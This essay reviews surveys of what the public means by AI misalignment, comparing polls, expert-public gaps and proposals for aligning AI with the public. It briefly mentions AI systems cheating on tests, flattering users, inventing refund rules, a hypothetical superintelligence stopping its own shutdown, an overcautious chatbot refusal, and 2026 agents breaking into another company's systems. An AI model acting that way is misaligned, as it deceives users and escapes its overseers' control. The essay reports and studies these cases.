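Nearly half of the answers concern AI that does roughly what its owners want, such as when an employer replaces staff with software or a company collects personal data to train its models. Making models more obedient would not satisfy these respondents.

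Only the 8 per cent who expect AI to become autonomous clearly have in mind a machine with aims of its own. One of them thought that AI was harmless for now but might, in ten to fifteen years, "work outside the parameters of its makers". This is very close to the research definition of misalignment, though the respondent didn't use the word. Many others in the group referred to *Terminator* or to Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in those films. Yam noticed that a notable share of respondents also brought up *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* in Pew's open answers.

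The 8 per cent therefore cover only the most dramatic part of the narrow sense. Researchers also call a model misaligned when it cheats on tests or flatters its users, but none of Civiqs's eleven categories covers such behaviour. Someone who had noticed it would probably have called it a mistake, and Civiqs would have counted that answer among the 21 per cent.

At least one respondent who complained about false output suggested that AI is designed for the wrong goal, calling it a machine "designed to give answers that look right, not answers that are accurate". On this description, looking right serves as a proxy for being right. Most people who complain about false output say only that the machine gets things wrong, and leave open whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned to aim at something else.

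The result also depends on whose definition of misalignment is used. If the ideal is task reliability, the 21 per cent would move to the last column, and the narrow total would rise from 8 to 29 per cent. The public would then be much closer to some engineers, but only because these engineers also call ordinary errors misalignment.

### "Control" and other doubtful cases

The four respondents whom Civiqs quotes under "Lack of control" all want somebody to control AI companies and their staff. One expects major problems unless AI is "properly regulated", and another accuses companies of chasing profit and neglecting safety features. A third doubts that the right safeguards exist, and a fourth asks who is monitoring the experts who write the code. None of them mentions a machine that nobody can stop, though they might also worry about one, since weak oversight would make it more likely.

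Pew's open answers contain the same ambiguity. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults between 9 and 15 June 2025. Of the 57 per cent who rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high, 17 per cent gave concern about people's ability to control AI as their main reason. Pew's example from this group is a man in his sixties who expects society to be too slow to regulate AI and plan for the upheaval.

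When Wiblin asked Yam what people meant by loss of control, she gave a different example. One respondent wrote that AI had already surpassed human intellect and that this was scary and dangerous, and one of Yam's colleagues labeled the answer a Terminator scenario. Yam also connected control with wanting to know whether a person or a machine made a picture or a text. About seven in ten respondents thought it important to be able to tell, and about half weren't confident that they could. So "control" can refer to laws, to runaway machines, or to a person's ability to tell whether a machine made what they see online. A pollster who counts all of these as fear of losing control of AI will overstate how many people share the researchers' worry about takeover.

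Bias is harder to classify. One Civiqs respondent believed that programmers manipulate AI for political ends. If that is true, the system does what its developers intend, and the harm to users is misalignment only in the broad sense. Another respondent blamed training data that come from "flawed human beings", in which case the developers may not have intended the bias. DeepMind's researchers would call the resulting harm misalignment because it comes from the training, while other people would just say that the system does its job badly.

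A single case can involve both kinds of bias. Google's image generator once showed some of America's founding fathers as Black and some German soldiers of the Second World War as Asian women. According to *Study Report*, Travis M.'s write-up of a survey for the website Clearer Thinking, many commentators blamed an attempt to remove bias from the model. If they are right, Google deliberately changed how the model depicted people but almost certainly didn't want these pictures. Counting every complaint about bias as misalignment in the narrow sense would raise the total in the last column to only 15 per cent.

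Deepfakes and malicious use are easier to classify, since both need a person who wants to deceive or steal. Together they come to 22 per cent, one point more than false output, which looks like the leading concern because Civiqs reports the two separately.

### What the question left out

The word "unsafe" in the question shaped the answers by leading people to think of dangers. Someone who mainly objects to AI as unfair or useless might not have said so. Some respondents raised other objections anyway. One wrote, "It's not that I'm concerned about the safety," and went on to call the environmental impact horrendous.

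When Pew asked people why they saw high risks for society, the most common answer, at 27 per cent, was the erosion of human abilities and connections, such as people becoming lazy or less able to think for themselves. A schoolteacher in her forties worried that children would use AI to avoid the struggle that real learning requires. Fewer people named damage to accurate information (18 per cent) or crime and other nefarious uses (11 per cent). In the Civiqs answers, dependence came fourth, at 11 per cent. Pew's questionnaire also included questions about AI's effects on human abilities, which may have prompted some of these answers. But the two surveys' answers would probably have differed anyway, because Pew asked about risks to society and Civiqs about the safety of a product.

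Civiqs also gave each answer a single code, based on the worry the respondent expressed most strongly. Someone who wrote three lines about fraud and one about superintelligence counts only under malicious use. The 8 per cent is therefore the share of people who stressed autonomous AI most, and more may have mentioned it. An AI system helped with the coding and Civiqs staff reviewed the results, but the report gives no figure for how often human coders would have agreed. This matters because the categories overlap. Complaints about false information fell under three headings, depending on whether respondents blamed the machine, a liar or a faked video.

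Civiqs weighted the answers to represent registered voters, who differ somewhat from adults in general. It estimated that about half of Americans had never used a chatbot, so many respondents probably knew AI mainly from the news, films or other people. They also wrote their answers before the agent break-ins of 2026, when AI systems worked outside the parameters of their makers. The same question might now put more answers in the last column.

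### Choosing from a list

Other pollsters show people a list of dangers and ask how they feel about each one. The largest survey of this kind comes from Anthropic, a company that develops AI. For the first results of its Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried".

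Job loss worried the most respondents (64 per cent), followed by cognitive dependency (56 per cent) and misinformation (52 per cent). Anthropic concludes that Americans are generally more concerned about misuse than about misalignment, since they cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". Its main results don't give a figure for going rogue, but every harm worried at least a quarter of respondents, and only the top three worried more than half. Between a quarter and a half of Americans must therefore have had at least some worry about a rogue AI.

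This is several times the 8 per cent in the Civiqs answers, and the difference in method probably explains much of the gap. Job loss shows the same pattern. It was the main concern of 9 per cent in the Civiqs study and of 9 per cent of those who saw high risks in Pew's, but 64 per cent ticked it on Anthropic's list. Open questions record what people think of first, while a list also picks up mild worries they wouldn't have raised themselves, so neither figure shows how many people are seriously worried about AI.

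Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject. It chose the 20 harms, decided which to call misuse, and used the publication to draw attention to its own policy proposals. But YouGov did the interviewing, and some findings are unflattering to the whole industry. Only 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list.

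The Clearer Thinking survey is much smaller but gives its definitions in full. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated 16 concerns, one at a time and in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, job losses, concentration of power and autonomous weapons. In the top three, people or governments use AI against others, which agrees with Anthropic's finding about misuse.

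Two of the 16 items are close to the fear of losing control to machines. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" ranked seventh. Its definition describes people gradually leaving decisions to software, such as which videos to watch next, and doesn't require the software to disobey anyone. "Superintelligence" ranked thirteenth, below plagiarism and inequality. Half of the participants also read a longer description, in which a superintelligence whose goal is to make as much money as possible takes over the planet's resources and stops anyone from switching it off. This is a textbook example of misalignment in the narrow sense, but the description also mentions a single person using such a machine to control the whole world, so the item mixes misalignment with misuse.

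Every item except the last, the suffering of AI systems themselves, had an average rating above 2, or "somewhat concerned", so even most of the low-ranked items worried people. The sample of 403 was too small to establish the order of many neighbouring items, although the top three were clearly above the bottom twelve. The longer descriptions raised the average rating by only 0.14 points, which could easily be chance.

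Travis M. also found that people who worried about one item tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. So a rating for superintelligence partly measures general unease about AI. Someone who dislikes AI in general could answer a survey without distinguishing misuse, incompetence and misalignment.

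A list can also leave out what matters most to people. Clearer Thinking compiled its 16 items from worries its team had found online or heard in person. None of them is simply a chatbot giving its user a wrong answer, though complaints of that kind make up much of the largest Civiqs category. The survey's "misinformation" item is about the creation and rapid spread of false content, with deepfakes and swarms of bots as examples. The closest item to ordinary error is low-quality AI content, which came fourteenth.

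By contrast, *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the public fears AI getting out of control, while prominent people in AI talk more about regulation. The study compared the fears and hopes of 330 Americans, collected through an interactive website, with interviews that 100 prominent people in AI had given to *Time* magazine. The website also let participants explore what the prominent people had said, which may have directed their attention to larger questions than a short survey does. The Pew and Civiqs answers also show that people can both fear AI getting out of control and want it regulated.

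### What people picture when they hear "AI"

All of these surveys assume that respondents have roughly the same thing in mind when they judge AI. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of opinion research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that "AI is not just one thing" and that even experts disagree about what counts as AI. Pollsters have asked about chatbots, driverless cars, algorithms and robots, and often about AI in general. Many pollsters assume, without checking, that respondents are familiar with AI.

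In August 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans which of ten answers first came to mind when they thought of AI. The most common was robotic automation systems, at 20 per cent, followed by text-generation tools at 13 per cent and customer support chatbots at 10 per cent. People aged 45 and over were most likely to think of robots, while younger adults more often thought of text-generation tools. In a second poll, 76 per cent agreed that a chatbot answering customers' questions was an example of AI, but only 46 per cent said the same of a fitness tracker that analyses sleep.

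People's comparisons for AI are just as varied. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from the public and sorted them into 20 main groups. The three largest were a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10 per cent), a brain that can reason (10 per cent) and a powerful search engine (9 per cent). Smaller groups compared AI to a distorted mirror, a dog in training, an unexplored ocean, a fairy godmother or a god. Such comparisons give an idea of a person's mental model, their working picture of how something operates. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) contrasts a picture of AI as a bodiless, autonomous and sentient being with one of AI as a competent assistant. Someone who thinks of AI as a calculator will expect wrong answers and dishonest users, but the idea that it might pursue its own aims will not make sense to them.

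People's opinions of AI seem to vary with what they picture when asked about it. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* set out to explain why two polls from 2025 disagreed. Ipsos found Americans evenly split on whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks (42 to 41 per cent), while Pew found five times as many people concerned as excited. On 30 October 2025 Second Raven asked 500 American adults the Ipsos question, and an AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing.

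Most people had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, and others of voice assistants, search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic. Opinions differed more between people who considered only the effects on individuals, such as saving time, and the 36 per cent who also considered effects on society. In the first group, 62 per cent thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks and 10 per cent disagreed. In the second, 31 per cent thought so and 39 per cent disagreed.

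The data don't establish Second Raven's claim that what respondents were thinking of entirely determined their answers. People who already distrust AI may be quicker to think of job losses and surveillance, and because the interviewer asked what they had in mind only after they had answered, some may have looked for reasons that fit their answers. Of the 500 respondents, 50 per cent agreed and 20 per cent disagreed, a much more favourable result than Ipsos got with the same question. But the pattern fits the Clearer Thinking results, in which 55 per cent were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and only 35 per cent about its effects on their own lives. Someone who thinks AI helps her but threatens the country could truthfully give different answers to different pollsters.

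Some of the systems that researchers worry about may never come up in such surveys, because people don't think of them as AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that respondents to the 2018 survey saw ten applications, all of which used AI, and ticked those they thought did. Majorities ticked virtual assistants (63 per cent) and driverless cars (56 per cent), but not Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, or recommendations from Netflix and Amazon. Recommender systems are among the standard examples of misalignment, in both senses of the word. A father who blames a video feed for his children's lack of sleep might therefore not mention it when a pollster asks what is wrong with AI.

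The wording of the question mattered too. Other respondents got the same ten applications with the word "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" in place of "AI". The Centre for the Governance of AI lists significant differences between the terms for nine of the ten applications, although Dreksler and colleagues write that the survey found little difference. The only question on which the term made no difference was a separate one, about whether these technologies need careful management. The figures are old, and chatbots have since made many people more aware of AI. Careless answering also explains part of the result, since only 68 per cent of those who got the word "robotics" ticked industrial robots.

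## Aligned with whom: developers, users or the public

Nearly half of the Civiqs answers were about AI that does roughly what its owner wants. People who complain about such AI often object that it serves someone other than them. Two invented cases help show when this is a complaint about misalignment, and in which sense.

### A feed that keeps people watching

A company runs a video app and earns its money from advertisements, so it wants people to watch for as long as possible. Its engineers train the feed to maximize viewing time, and the average evening session grows from 40 minutes to 70. The feed is aligned by the company's standard, because viewing time is very nearly what the company wants, and the feed has found no loophole and has no aim that its makers overlooked.

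One of the viewers is a fourteen-year-old girl who often watches past midnight. Whether the feed is aligned with her depends on which of Gabriel's targets one chooses. It matches her revealed preferences, because she keeps watching. It may not match her informed preferences, if she regrets it every morning and wishes she had stopped at ten. Sleep is in her interest whatever she prefers. The company and her father can therefore both be right when the company says it gives its users what they choose and he says the feed works against his daughter.

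Society includes people who never open a video app but are still affected by it, such as a teacher whose pupils are half asleep, or the residents of a town where angry videos hold attention best and neighbours have stopped speaking to each other. Satisfied viewers don't show that the app's feed serves these people too. A feed that did serve society might anger many of its users, for example by switching itself off at ten o'clock at night.

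The engineers already know how to train a feed toward a chosen target, so they could train this one on something else, such as viewers' answers when the app asks them the next day whether the time was well spent. But the owner would lose advertising revenue, so somebody would have to persuade him to make the change or a law would have to compel him.

### A tool that replaces staff

An insurance company buys software to answer its customers' letters and calls, and then dismisses 40 of its 50 clerks. The developer designed the software for this purpose. It gives correct answers, passes difficult cases to the remaining clerks and never makes up an answer. The developer and the buyer both get what they intended, and customers no longer have to wait.

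The dismissed clerks don't own or use the software, so they can't claim, as the girl can, that a product should serve its users. Making the software more reliable doesn't help them. If an engineer improves it to handle the difficult cases too, the last ten clerks lose their jobs, even though the software is now better aligned by the standard of task reliability.

In the broad sense, the software is misaligned with the clerks. It is harder to say whether it is misaligned with society, because that depends on whether the clerks find other work, whether premiums fall and who keeps the money saved. People who agree about everything the software does can still disagree about this. Suppose the developer had rewarded the software for short calls, and it had learned to invent refund rules to get customers off the phone. Neither the developer nor the buyer would have wanted that, so it would be misalignment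 in the narrow sense, and a technical fix would help everyone except the clerks.

### Why intent alignment leaves the choice open

Christiano's definition refers to what the operator wants but doesn't say who the operator should be. The feed is aligned if the operator is the app's owner, but it may not be if the operator is the girl or the town. Even within a single paper, some researchers change whom AI should be aligned with. The abstract of *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* describes alignment as how well AI systems meet public expectations about safety, fairness and social values. The introduction refers instead to the developers' intentions and expectations, so the feed could count as aligned under the introduction's description but not the abstract's.

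There is a case for leaving open whom AI should be aligned with. A method for making systems reliably try to do what someone wants would be useful whoever that someone was, and without it neither the owner nor the public gets what it wants. Engineers can also work on the method without first settling a political argument.

But people who can afford to train or buy a system are in a much better position than others to become the operator. More obedient systems give them more of what they want, and nothing in the method requires them to consult the clerks. The method can also limit whose wishes count. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) points out that OpenAI asked the raters for InstructGPT to consider whether an answer was helpful, honest and harmless, then reduced their judgements to a single score. This kind of training cannot distinguish a rater's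 moral conviction from a preference for short paragraphs. Raters also have no way to say that they like an answer themselves but think it is bad for the public.

### Experts and the public

If the people who build AI think well of its effects and the public doesn't, that lends some support to the complaint that AI serves someone other than the public. Three recent surveys compare the two groups, but they mostly measure optimism and don't directly measure opinions about whose interests AI serves.

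The largest survey is the Pew Research Center's, which in 2024 covered more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 people in the United States who had published work on AI. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of the experts but only 17 per cent of the public sample expected AI's long-term impact to be positive. The experts were particularly hopeful about medical care, education and the economy. Both groups put inaccurate information among their most pressing concerns.

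Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. Each respondent saw a random 15 and rated how likely, risky and useful each development was, and whether it would be good or bad if it came true. The researchers converted all the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

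| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Good or bad: public | Good or bad: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys many jobs | 45.7 | 56.5 | −33.5 | 2.9 |
| creates many jobs | −30.5 | 16.0 | −4.9 | 44.0 |
| increases the wealth of many people | −18.4 | 24.1 | −9.5 | 38.9 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals | 24.5 | 55.2 | −45.5 | −21.8 |
| controls what messages we receive | 51.9 | 65.0 | −40.7 | −40.0 |
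| is influenced by an elite | 27.8 | 52.2 | −39.7 | −43.5 |
| **Average of all 71 statements** | **12.7** | **25.2** | **−19.7** | **−4.0** |

The two groups disagree most clearly about work. Both think AI is likely to destroy many jobs, but the public sees this as bad, while the experts are close to neutral. The experts also expect AI to create many jobs and make many people richer, which the public doubts. People who expect displaced workers to find better jobs have less reason to object to the losses.

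The public and experts both rate AI that controls what messages people receive at about −40. They are also about equally negative about an elite influencing AI, which experts consider considerably more likely than the public does.

Each participant rated 15 statements, so about 25 experts and 230 members of the public rated each one, which makes the experts' averages rough. The overall differences between the groups were small, and the two groups largely agreed on which developments were better or worse (a correlation of 0.855). The experts were also younger (a median age of 36.5, against 51), and 78 per cent were men, compared with just under half of the public sample. The main comparison doesn't adjust for age or gender, so expertise may explain only part of the gap.

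Some of the public's ratings look more like dislike of AI in general than judgements about particular statements. Few people object to new jobs, yet the public rated "creates many jobs" slightly below neutral. The public also gave −13.6 to AI that acts according to moral concepts, which many researchers would call aligned, while the experts gave it 46.3. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that such brief scenarios capture emotional reactions more than careful thought. When they compared individuals, they found that perceived risk lowered experts' opinion of AI only about half as strongly as the public's, but when they compared statements, risk mattered almost equally in both groups.

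Loakman and Lin's own 2025 survey comes closest to showing a clash of interests between practitioners and the public. They asked 76 practitioners, from universities and industry, and 212 other people whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available data without explicit consent. In favour were 31 per cent of practitioners and 4 per cent of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may have a conflict of interest, because free data speeds up their research and may bring them higher pay or promotion. Members of the public see companies profit from other people's unpaid work and see their own jobs under threat. Even so, 64 per cent of the practitioners opposed training without consent.

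The same survey found that 83 per cent of the public and 46 per cent of practitioners saw AI's present impact on society as negative. Given a list of areas, 56 per cent of the public could not name one in which AI did more good than harm, compared with 21 per cent of practitioners. The respondents were volunteers recruited through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people exchange surveys, and three in ten of the public sample worked in technology outside AI. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about any wider population, although Pew found a gap in the same direction.

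None of the surveys sampled the executives who decide what a feed should maximize. Most of the experts surveyed are researchers, and many are worried. About half of Loakman and Lin's practitioners expected AI's impact over roughly the next decade to be negative. A university researcher may have no more say over a video app than the girl's father does. The surveys show that experts and the public expect different things from AI, but they are weaker evidence that the two groups have opposed interests, and they can't show what owners want. Anthropic found very low trust in AI companies, which is more direct evidence that people think these companies serve someone else's interests.

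### What people ask for

To align AI with the public, developers would need to know what the public wants. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* reports two surveys from March 2024, with 1,756 respondents in the United States and 1,800 in Germany. Respondents rated how important four features were to them when choosing AI services, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

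| Feature | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to find and reduce bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive values and an ideal picture of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

In both countries, people cared most about accuracy and safety, less about correcting bias, and least about AI that promotes ideals. This order makes sense if people are more willing to let a company prevent obvious harm than to let it decide what a good society looks like. Women rated safety about half a point higher than men did, after allowing for other differences. Strong supporters of free speech also cared more about accuracy, safety and correcting bias. This is surprising because such people often oppose moderating social media, but they may not regard a chatbot's output as anybody's speech.

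Every average lies above the midpoint of the scale, so respondents on average wanted every feature to some degree. The researchers did not ask what they would give up. Someone who wants AI to be accurate and also to show an ideal society has to choose between the two when she asks for a picture of a typical board of directors. The question was also about choosing a service, which people do as customers. Someone might rate a feature as unimportant to himself and still want the law to require it. The difference between Germany and the United States is hard to interpret because the researchers used a different survey company in each country, and more than a quarter of the Germans never used AI, compared with about a tenth of the Americans.

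Open-ended answers show that people can mean different things by a word such as "accurate". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 such answers from PRISM, an existing collection of surveys and chatbot conversations. The respondents were English-speaking online workers from 75 countries, although only a few of them were in Africa, Asia or South America. Respondents had to imagine giving a language model principles that it would always try to follow, and describe in two to five sentences how it should and shouldn't behave.

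Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent. Friendliness and care came next at 23 per cent, followed by usefulness and politeness at 22 per cent each and protection from danger at 21 per cent.

Most of those who wanted truthfulness just asked for facts or accuracy, but some explained what they meant. Some wanted the model to present all sides of a question and let them decide. Others wanted the consensus of experts or reliable sources, and a smaller group mentioned peer review and fact-checking. Still others wanted the truth even if it was unpopular, and told the model to reject political correctness or censorship. All of these people asked for the truth, but they could disagree about whether a given answer is truthful. If a user asks whether a common vaccine is safe, a model that follows the expert consensus will say yes, and a user who distrusts official opinion may call that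 answer a lie. A model that gives every side equal weight will present the consensus alongside claims that most experts reject.

Respondents also disagreed about whether a model should seem human and about guardrails, the restrictions that make it refuse or soften certain answers. Of the 229 who mentioned seeming human, 57 per cent wanted it and 33 per cent didn't. One asked for replies that felt like talking to a real person, while another found the idea "very creepy". Of the 162 responses that mentioned guardrails, 65 per cent were in favour, 23 per cent were against and the rest were mixed. One critic complained that a model had refused to help rehearse a difficult conversation with a transphobic parent, although the restriction was presumably meant to protect people like this user.

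Some respondents here also complained that AI serves someone else. More of them opposed AI influencing users or taking sides (18 per cent) than any other trait. Respondents suspected designers, companies, governments and religious bodies of putting bias into the models. Some objected to a Western or white male viewpoint, while others objected to a "woke" one.

The answers averaged 40 words and, like other open answers, show what came to mind first. Someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted, and the great majority mentioned neither guardrails nor human likeness. Sorting the answers also required judgement, and two people who independently coded the same sample agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but the quotations clearly show conflicting definitions of truth.

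What people choose can also differ from what they ask for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the PRISM conversations and found 12 model responses that made factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one error, and in two cases the user chose the option with the most mistakes. One person dismissed correct answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda. The sample is tiny and the models are old, but the problem is general. Developers who train a model on such choices may make it less truthful, even though the people choosing want the truth.

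### Can the public set the target?

Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, think that much of this disagreement is about means. They imagine Alice, who rates a chatbot's replies to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, but she isn't a doctor and may prefer a reply that would do harm. Her ratings reflect both what she wants and what she predicts each reply would do. Another rater with the same goal may predict different effects, and the two will seem to disagree about values.

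The researchers therefore asked the public about goals and left the means to experts. They chose three kinds of request related to mental health, from general questions to high-risk situations. About 300 Americans first discussed what they wanted from a chatbot in such cases. To find statements with support across the population, the researchers scored each one by the level of agreement in the group that agreed with it least. If 95 per cent of one party and 60 per cent of the other agree with a statement, for example, it scores no more than 60. A language model turned the best statements into draft objectives, and seven mental health experts revised them. About 300 other Americans then voted on the revised objectives. The researchers kept those that more than 75 per cent of voters supported overall and more than 66 per cent supported in every group.

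Support for the finished sets was between 96 and 98 per cent overall, and at least 92 per cent in every group by age, religion, party or other characteristics. In an earlier project, Konya and several of the same colleagues asked Americans to approve a policy for how chatbots should behave in mental health conversations, and support reached only 76 per cent. They suspect that people agree more easily on objectives than on policies.

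The experts next wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of request. Each rule's weight is the share of experts who thought it would help achieve an objective minus the share who thought it would hurt, averaged over all the objectives. Another language model then rated how well a reply followed each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it), and the reply's final score is the weighted average of these ratings. For example, if a reply follows a rule with weight 0.6 and breaks a rule with weight 0.2, its score is (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × −1) ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. On 65 test replies, these scores correlated strongly (0.841) with experts' judgements of whether the replies met the objectives.

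So public input can produce a target precise enough for a computer to apply. But the near-unanimous support partly results from the procedure, which looked for agreement from the start and removed objectives that fell short. Konya and colleagues say they concentrated on shared wishes and left conflicting ones to future work. They also chose a subject on which people mostly want the same thing, since hardly anyone wants a person in a crisis to come to harm. In a similar vote on the insurance company's software, people might almost unanimously approve "good service" and "fair treatment of workers" without settling whether the 40 clerks could keep their jobs.

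The experts also have more influence than the division of labour suggests. They rewrote the public's objectives, wrote the rules and judged the test replies, so the high correlation shows that the rules reproduce expert opinion. The study didn't test whether users would fare better. The public never voted on the rules, so the experts make any choices of values within them, such as when to override a user's wish for privacy.

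Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale draw nearly the opposite conclusion from their data. They argue that people's wishes are too varied and context-dependent to fit into a single score, and that building one aligned model for everyone assumes a consensus that doesn't exist. The difficulty can be logical. Suppose that three equally large groups rank three ways of answering a question about an illegal drug.

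| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious users | Refuse | Answer with a warning | Answer plainly |
| Practical users | Answer with a warning | Answer plainly | Refuse |
| Users who hate lectures | Answer plainly | Refuse | Answer with a warning |

Two thirds of these users prefer refusing to warning, two thirds prefer warning to answering plainly, and two thirds prefer answering plainly to refusing. No single score can agree with all three majorities, because refusing would have to score higher than itself. A developer who fits the usual kind of preference model to equal numbers of these comparisons will get the same score for all three replies, as if users had no preference among them. Political theorists have known about such cycles since the eighteenth century. The numbers here were chosen to produce one, and real opinions often have a clear majority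 winner. That gives the developer a single target, but the minority must accept a reply it didn't prefer.

Developers can also miss a preference because raters never get the chance to express it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared the answers of 21 language models with people's preferences on two scales of cultural values. In English, nearly all the answers were secular on one scale and individualist on the other, a combination that matched only 41 per cent of the human preference scores. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, a set of four answers from a model contained none that leaned towards traditional values or security and survival, so a rater with such values could only choose the answer she disliked least. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that developers who train a model on human feedback also affect the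 result through their choice of raters, rating scale and method of combining disagreements.

A growing body of research, called pluralistic alignment, therefore no longer tries to align models with a single target. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this approach with aligning every model to a "Silicon Valley default". *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three versions. A model can present the range of reasonable views in a single answer. It can let users or groups steer it towards their own view. Or it can vary its answers so that, over many conversations, they match the spread of opinion in a population.

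Each version has drawbacks. A model whose answers matched the distribution of opinion about human likeness might be warm with one customer and cold with the next, and the *Roadmap* questions whether such variation suits customer support. It also warns that one model may not be able to satisfy all three versions, and it deliberately leaves open whom to align to. Someone has to choose the population, which again raises the question of who the principal is. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), few papers have tried to match a model's answers to the distribution of human values. One that did used separate models to represent different communities and weighted them by size, for example by the shares of Democrats and Republicans. This works only if each model accurately represents its community, which is difficult to test.

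Steering seems the most practical answer to the PRISM responses. People who want a friendly model could have one, and people who find friendliness creepy could avoid it. Many respondents asked for this by adding "unless requested" to their instructions, though the survey question had encouraged them to think about different situations. But steering makes the individual user the principal, which can fail other people who are affected. The feed, for example, already adapts to the girl but does nothing for her teacher or the town.

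Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale mention a compromise proposed by Kirk and colleagues, who would let people adjust a model to their liking within limits set by a community. Procedures like Chain of Alignment could then supply limits that nearly everyone accepts, and users could steer the rest. People would still disagree about guardrails, because guardrails are themselves limits and a quarter of the PRISM respondents who mentioned them wanted fewer or none.

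Either way, the owner has to accept the result. Konya and colleagues suggest that developers could use their scores to train models or restrict what they do, and that regulators could check models against the public's objectives before release. The video company has little reason to use the scores this way voluntarily if the public's first objective is for children to be asleep by ten.

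## Fear that AI will act on its own

In the examples of the video feed and the insurance software, a person chose what the software should do. Films have made people familiar with another danger, in which a machine makes its own decisions and turns against people. This is the lay idea about AI that comes closest to the narrow sense of misalignment, because the machine departs from what its makers intended. Only 8 per cent of respondents to the 2025 Civiqs poll put this danger first. In September 2026, two months after agents built by OpenAI had broken into another company's systems, pollsters asked Americans directly about the danger of AI acting on its own.

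### The polls of autumn 2026

YouGov interviewed 2,051 American adults for CBS News between 16 and 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of them worried that AI models would "act on their own to harm people", but even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. A large share believed other countries could use AI this way, according to CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms*. Respondents who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects, while age and party made little difference.

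When Quinnipiac University Poll asked respondents to choose the greater concern for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 52 per cent chose "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33 per cent chose "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity". Another 2 per cent volunteered that they expected no harm, and 12 per cent had no opinion. The poll also found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. So at least 40 per cent were concerned about human survival but did not see autonomous agents as the greater danger.

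The 52 per cent who chose "used by humans to do harm" are not all worried about misuse in the strict sense. The phrase brings to mind a criminal or a hostile army, but someone who thinks that employers harm humanity by replacing their staff would probably choose it too. The other option is more precise, but people who fear that careless companies will release agents they can't control are worried about both the companies and the agents, and had to pick one answer.

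The third poll was about government policy. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans. About as many said the same about protecting workers. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly.

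As in Pew's open answers, "control" could refer to laws or to runaway machines. "Human control" also doesn't specify which humans. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many of the people who want AI under human control presumably don't want those leaders to control it.

Associated Press reporters interviewed some of the AP-NORC respondents for *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, published in the Los Angeles Times. A truck driver from rural Minnesota names job losses, including his own, as his main concern, and imagines self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He then brings up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and adds that people relate to the film. A pollster who counted mentions of *Terminator* would put him among those who fear a machine revolt, but the trucks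 he describes do what a haulage company would want. A retirement-age woman in New Mexico told the reporters that AI "progresses fast on its own" once it gets started. She was talking about the technology's momentum, which didn't bother her.

### How many people fear extinction

Pollsters get very different figures for what looks like a single fear.

| Poll | What respondents were asked about | Share |
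|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | Concerned that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" | 48% |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | Concerned about the possibility that AI will end the human race | 52% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | See a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

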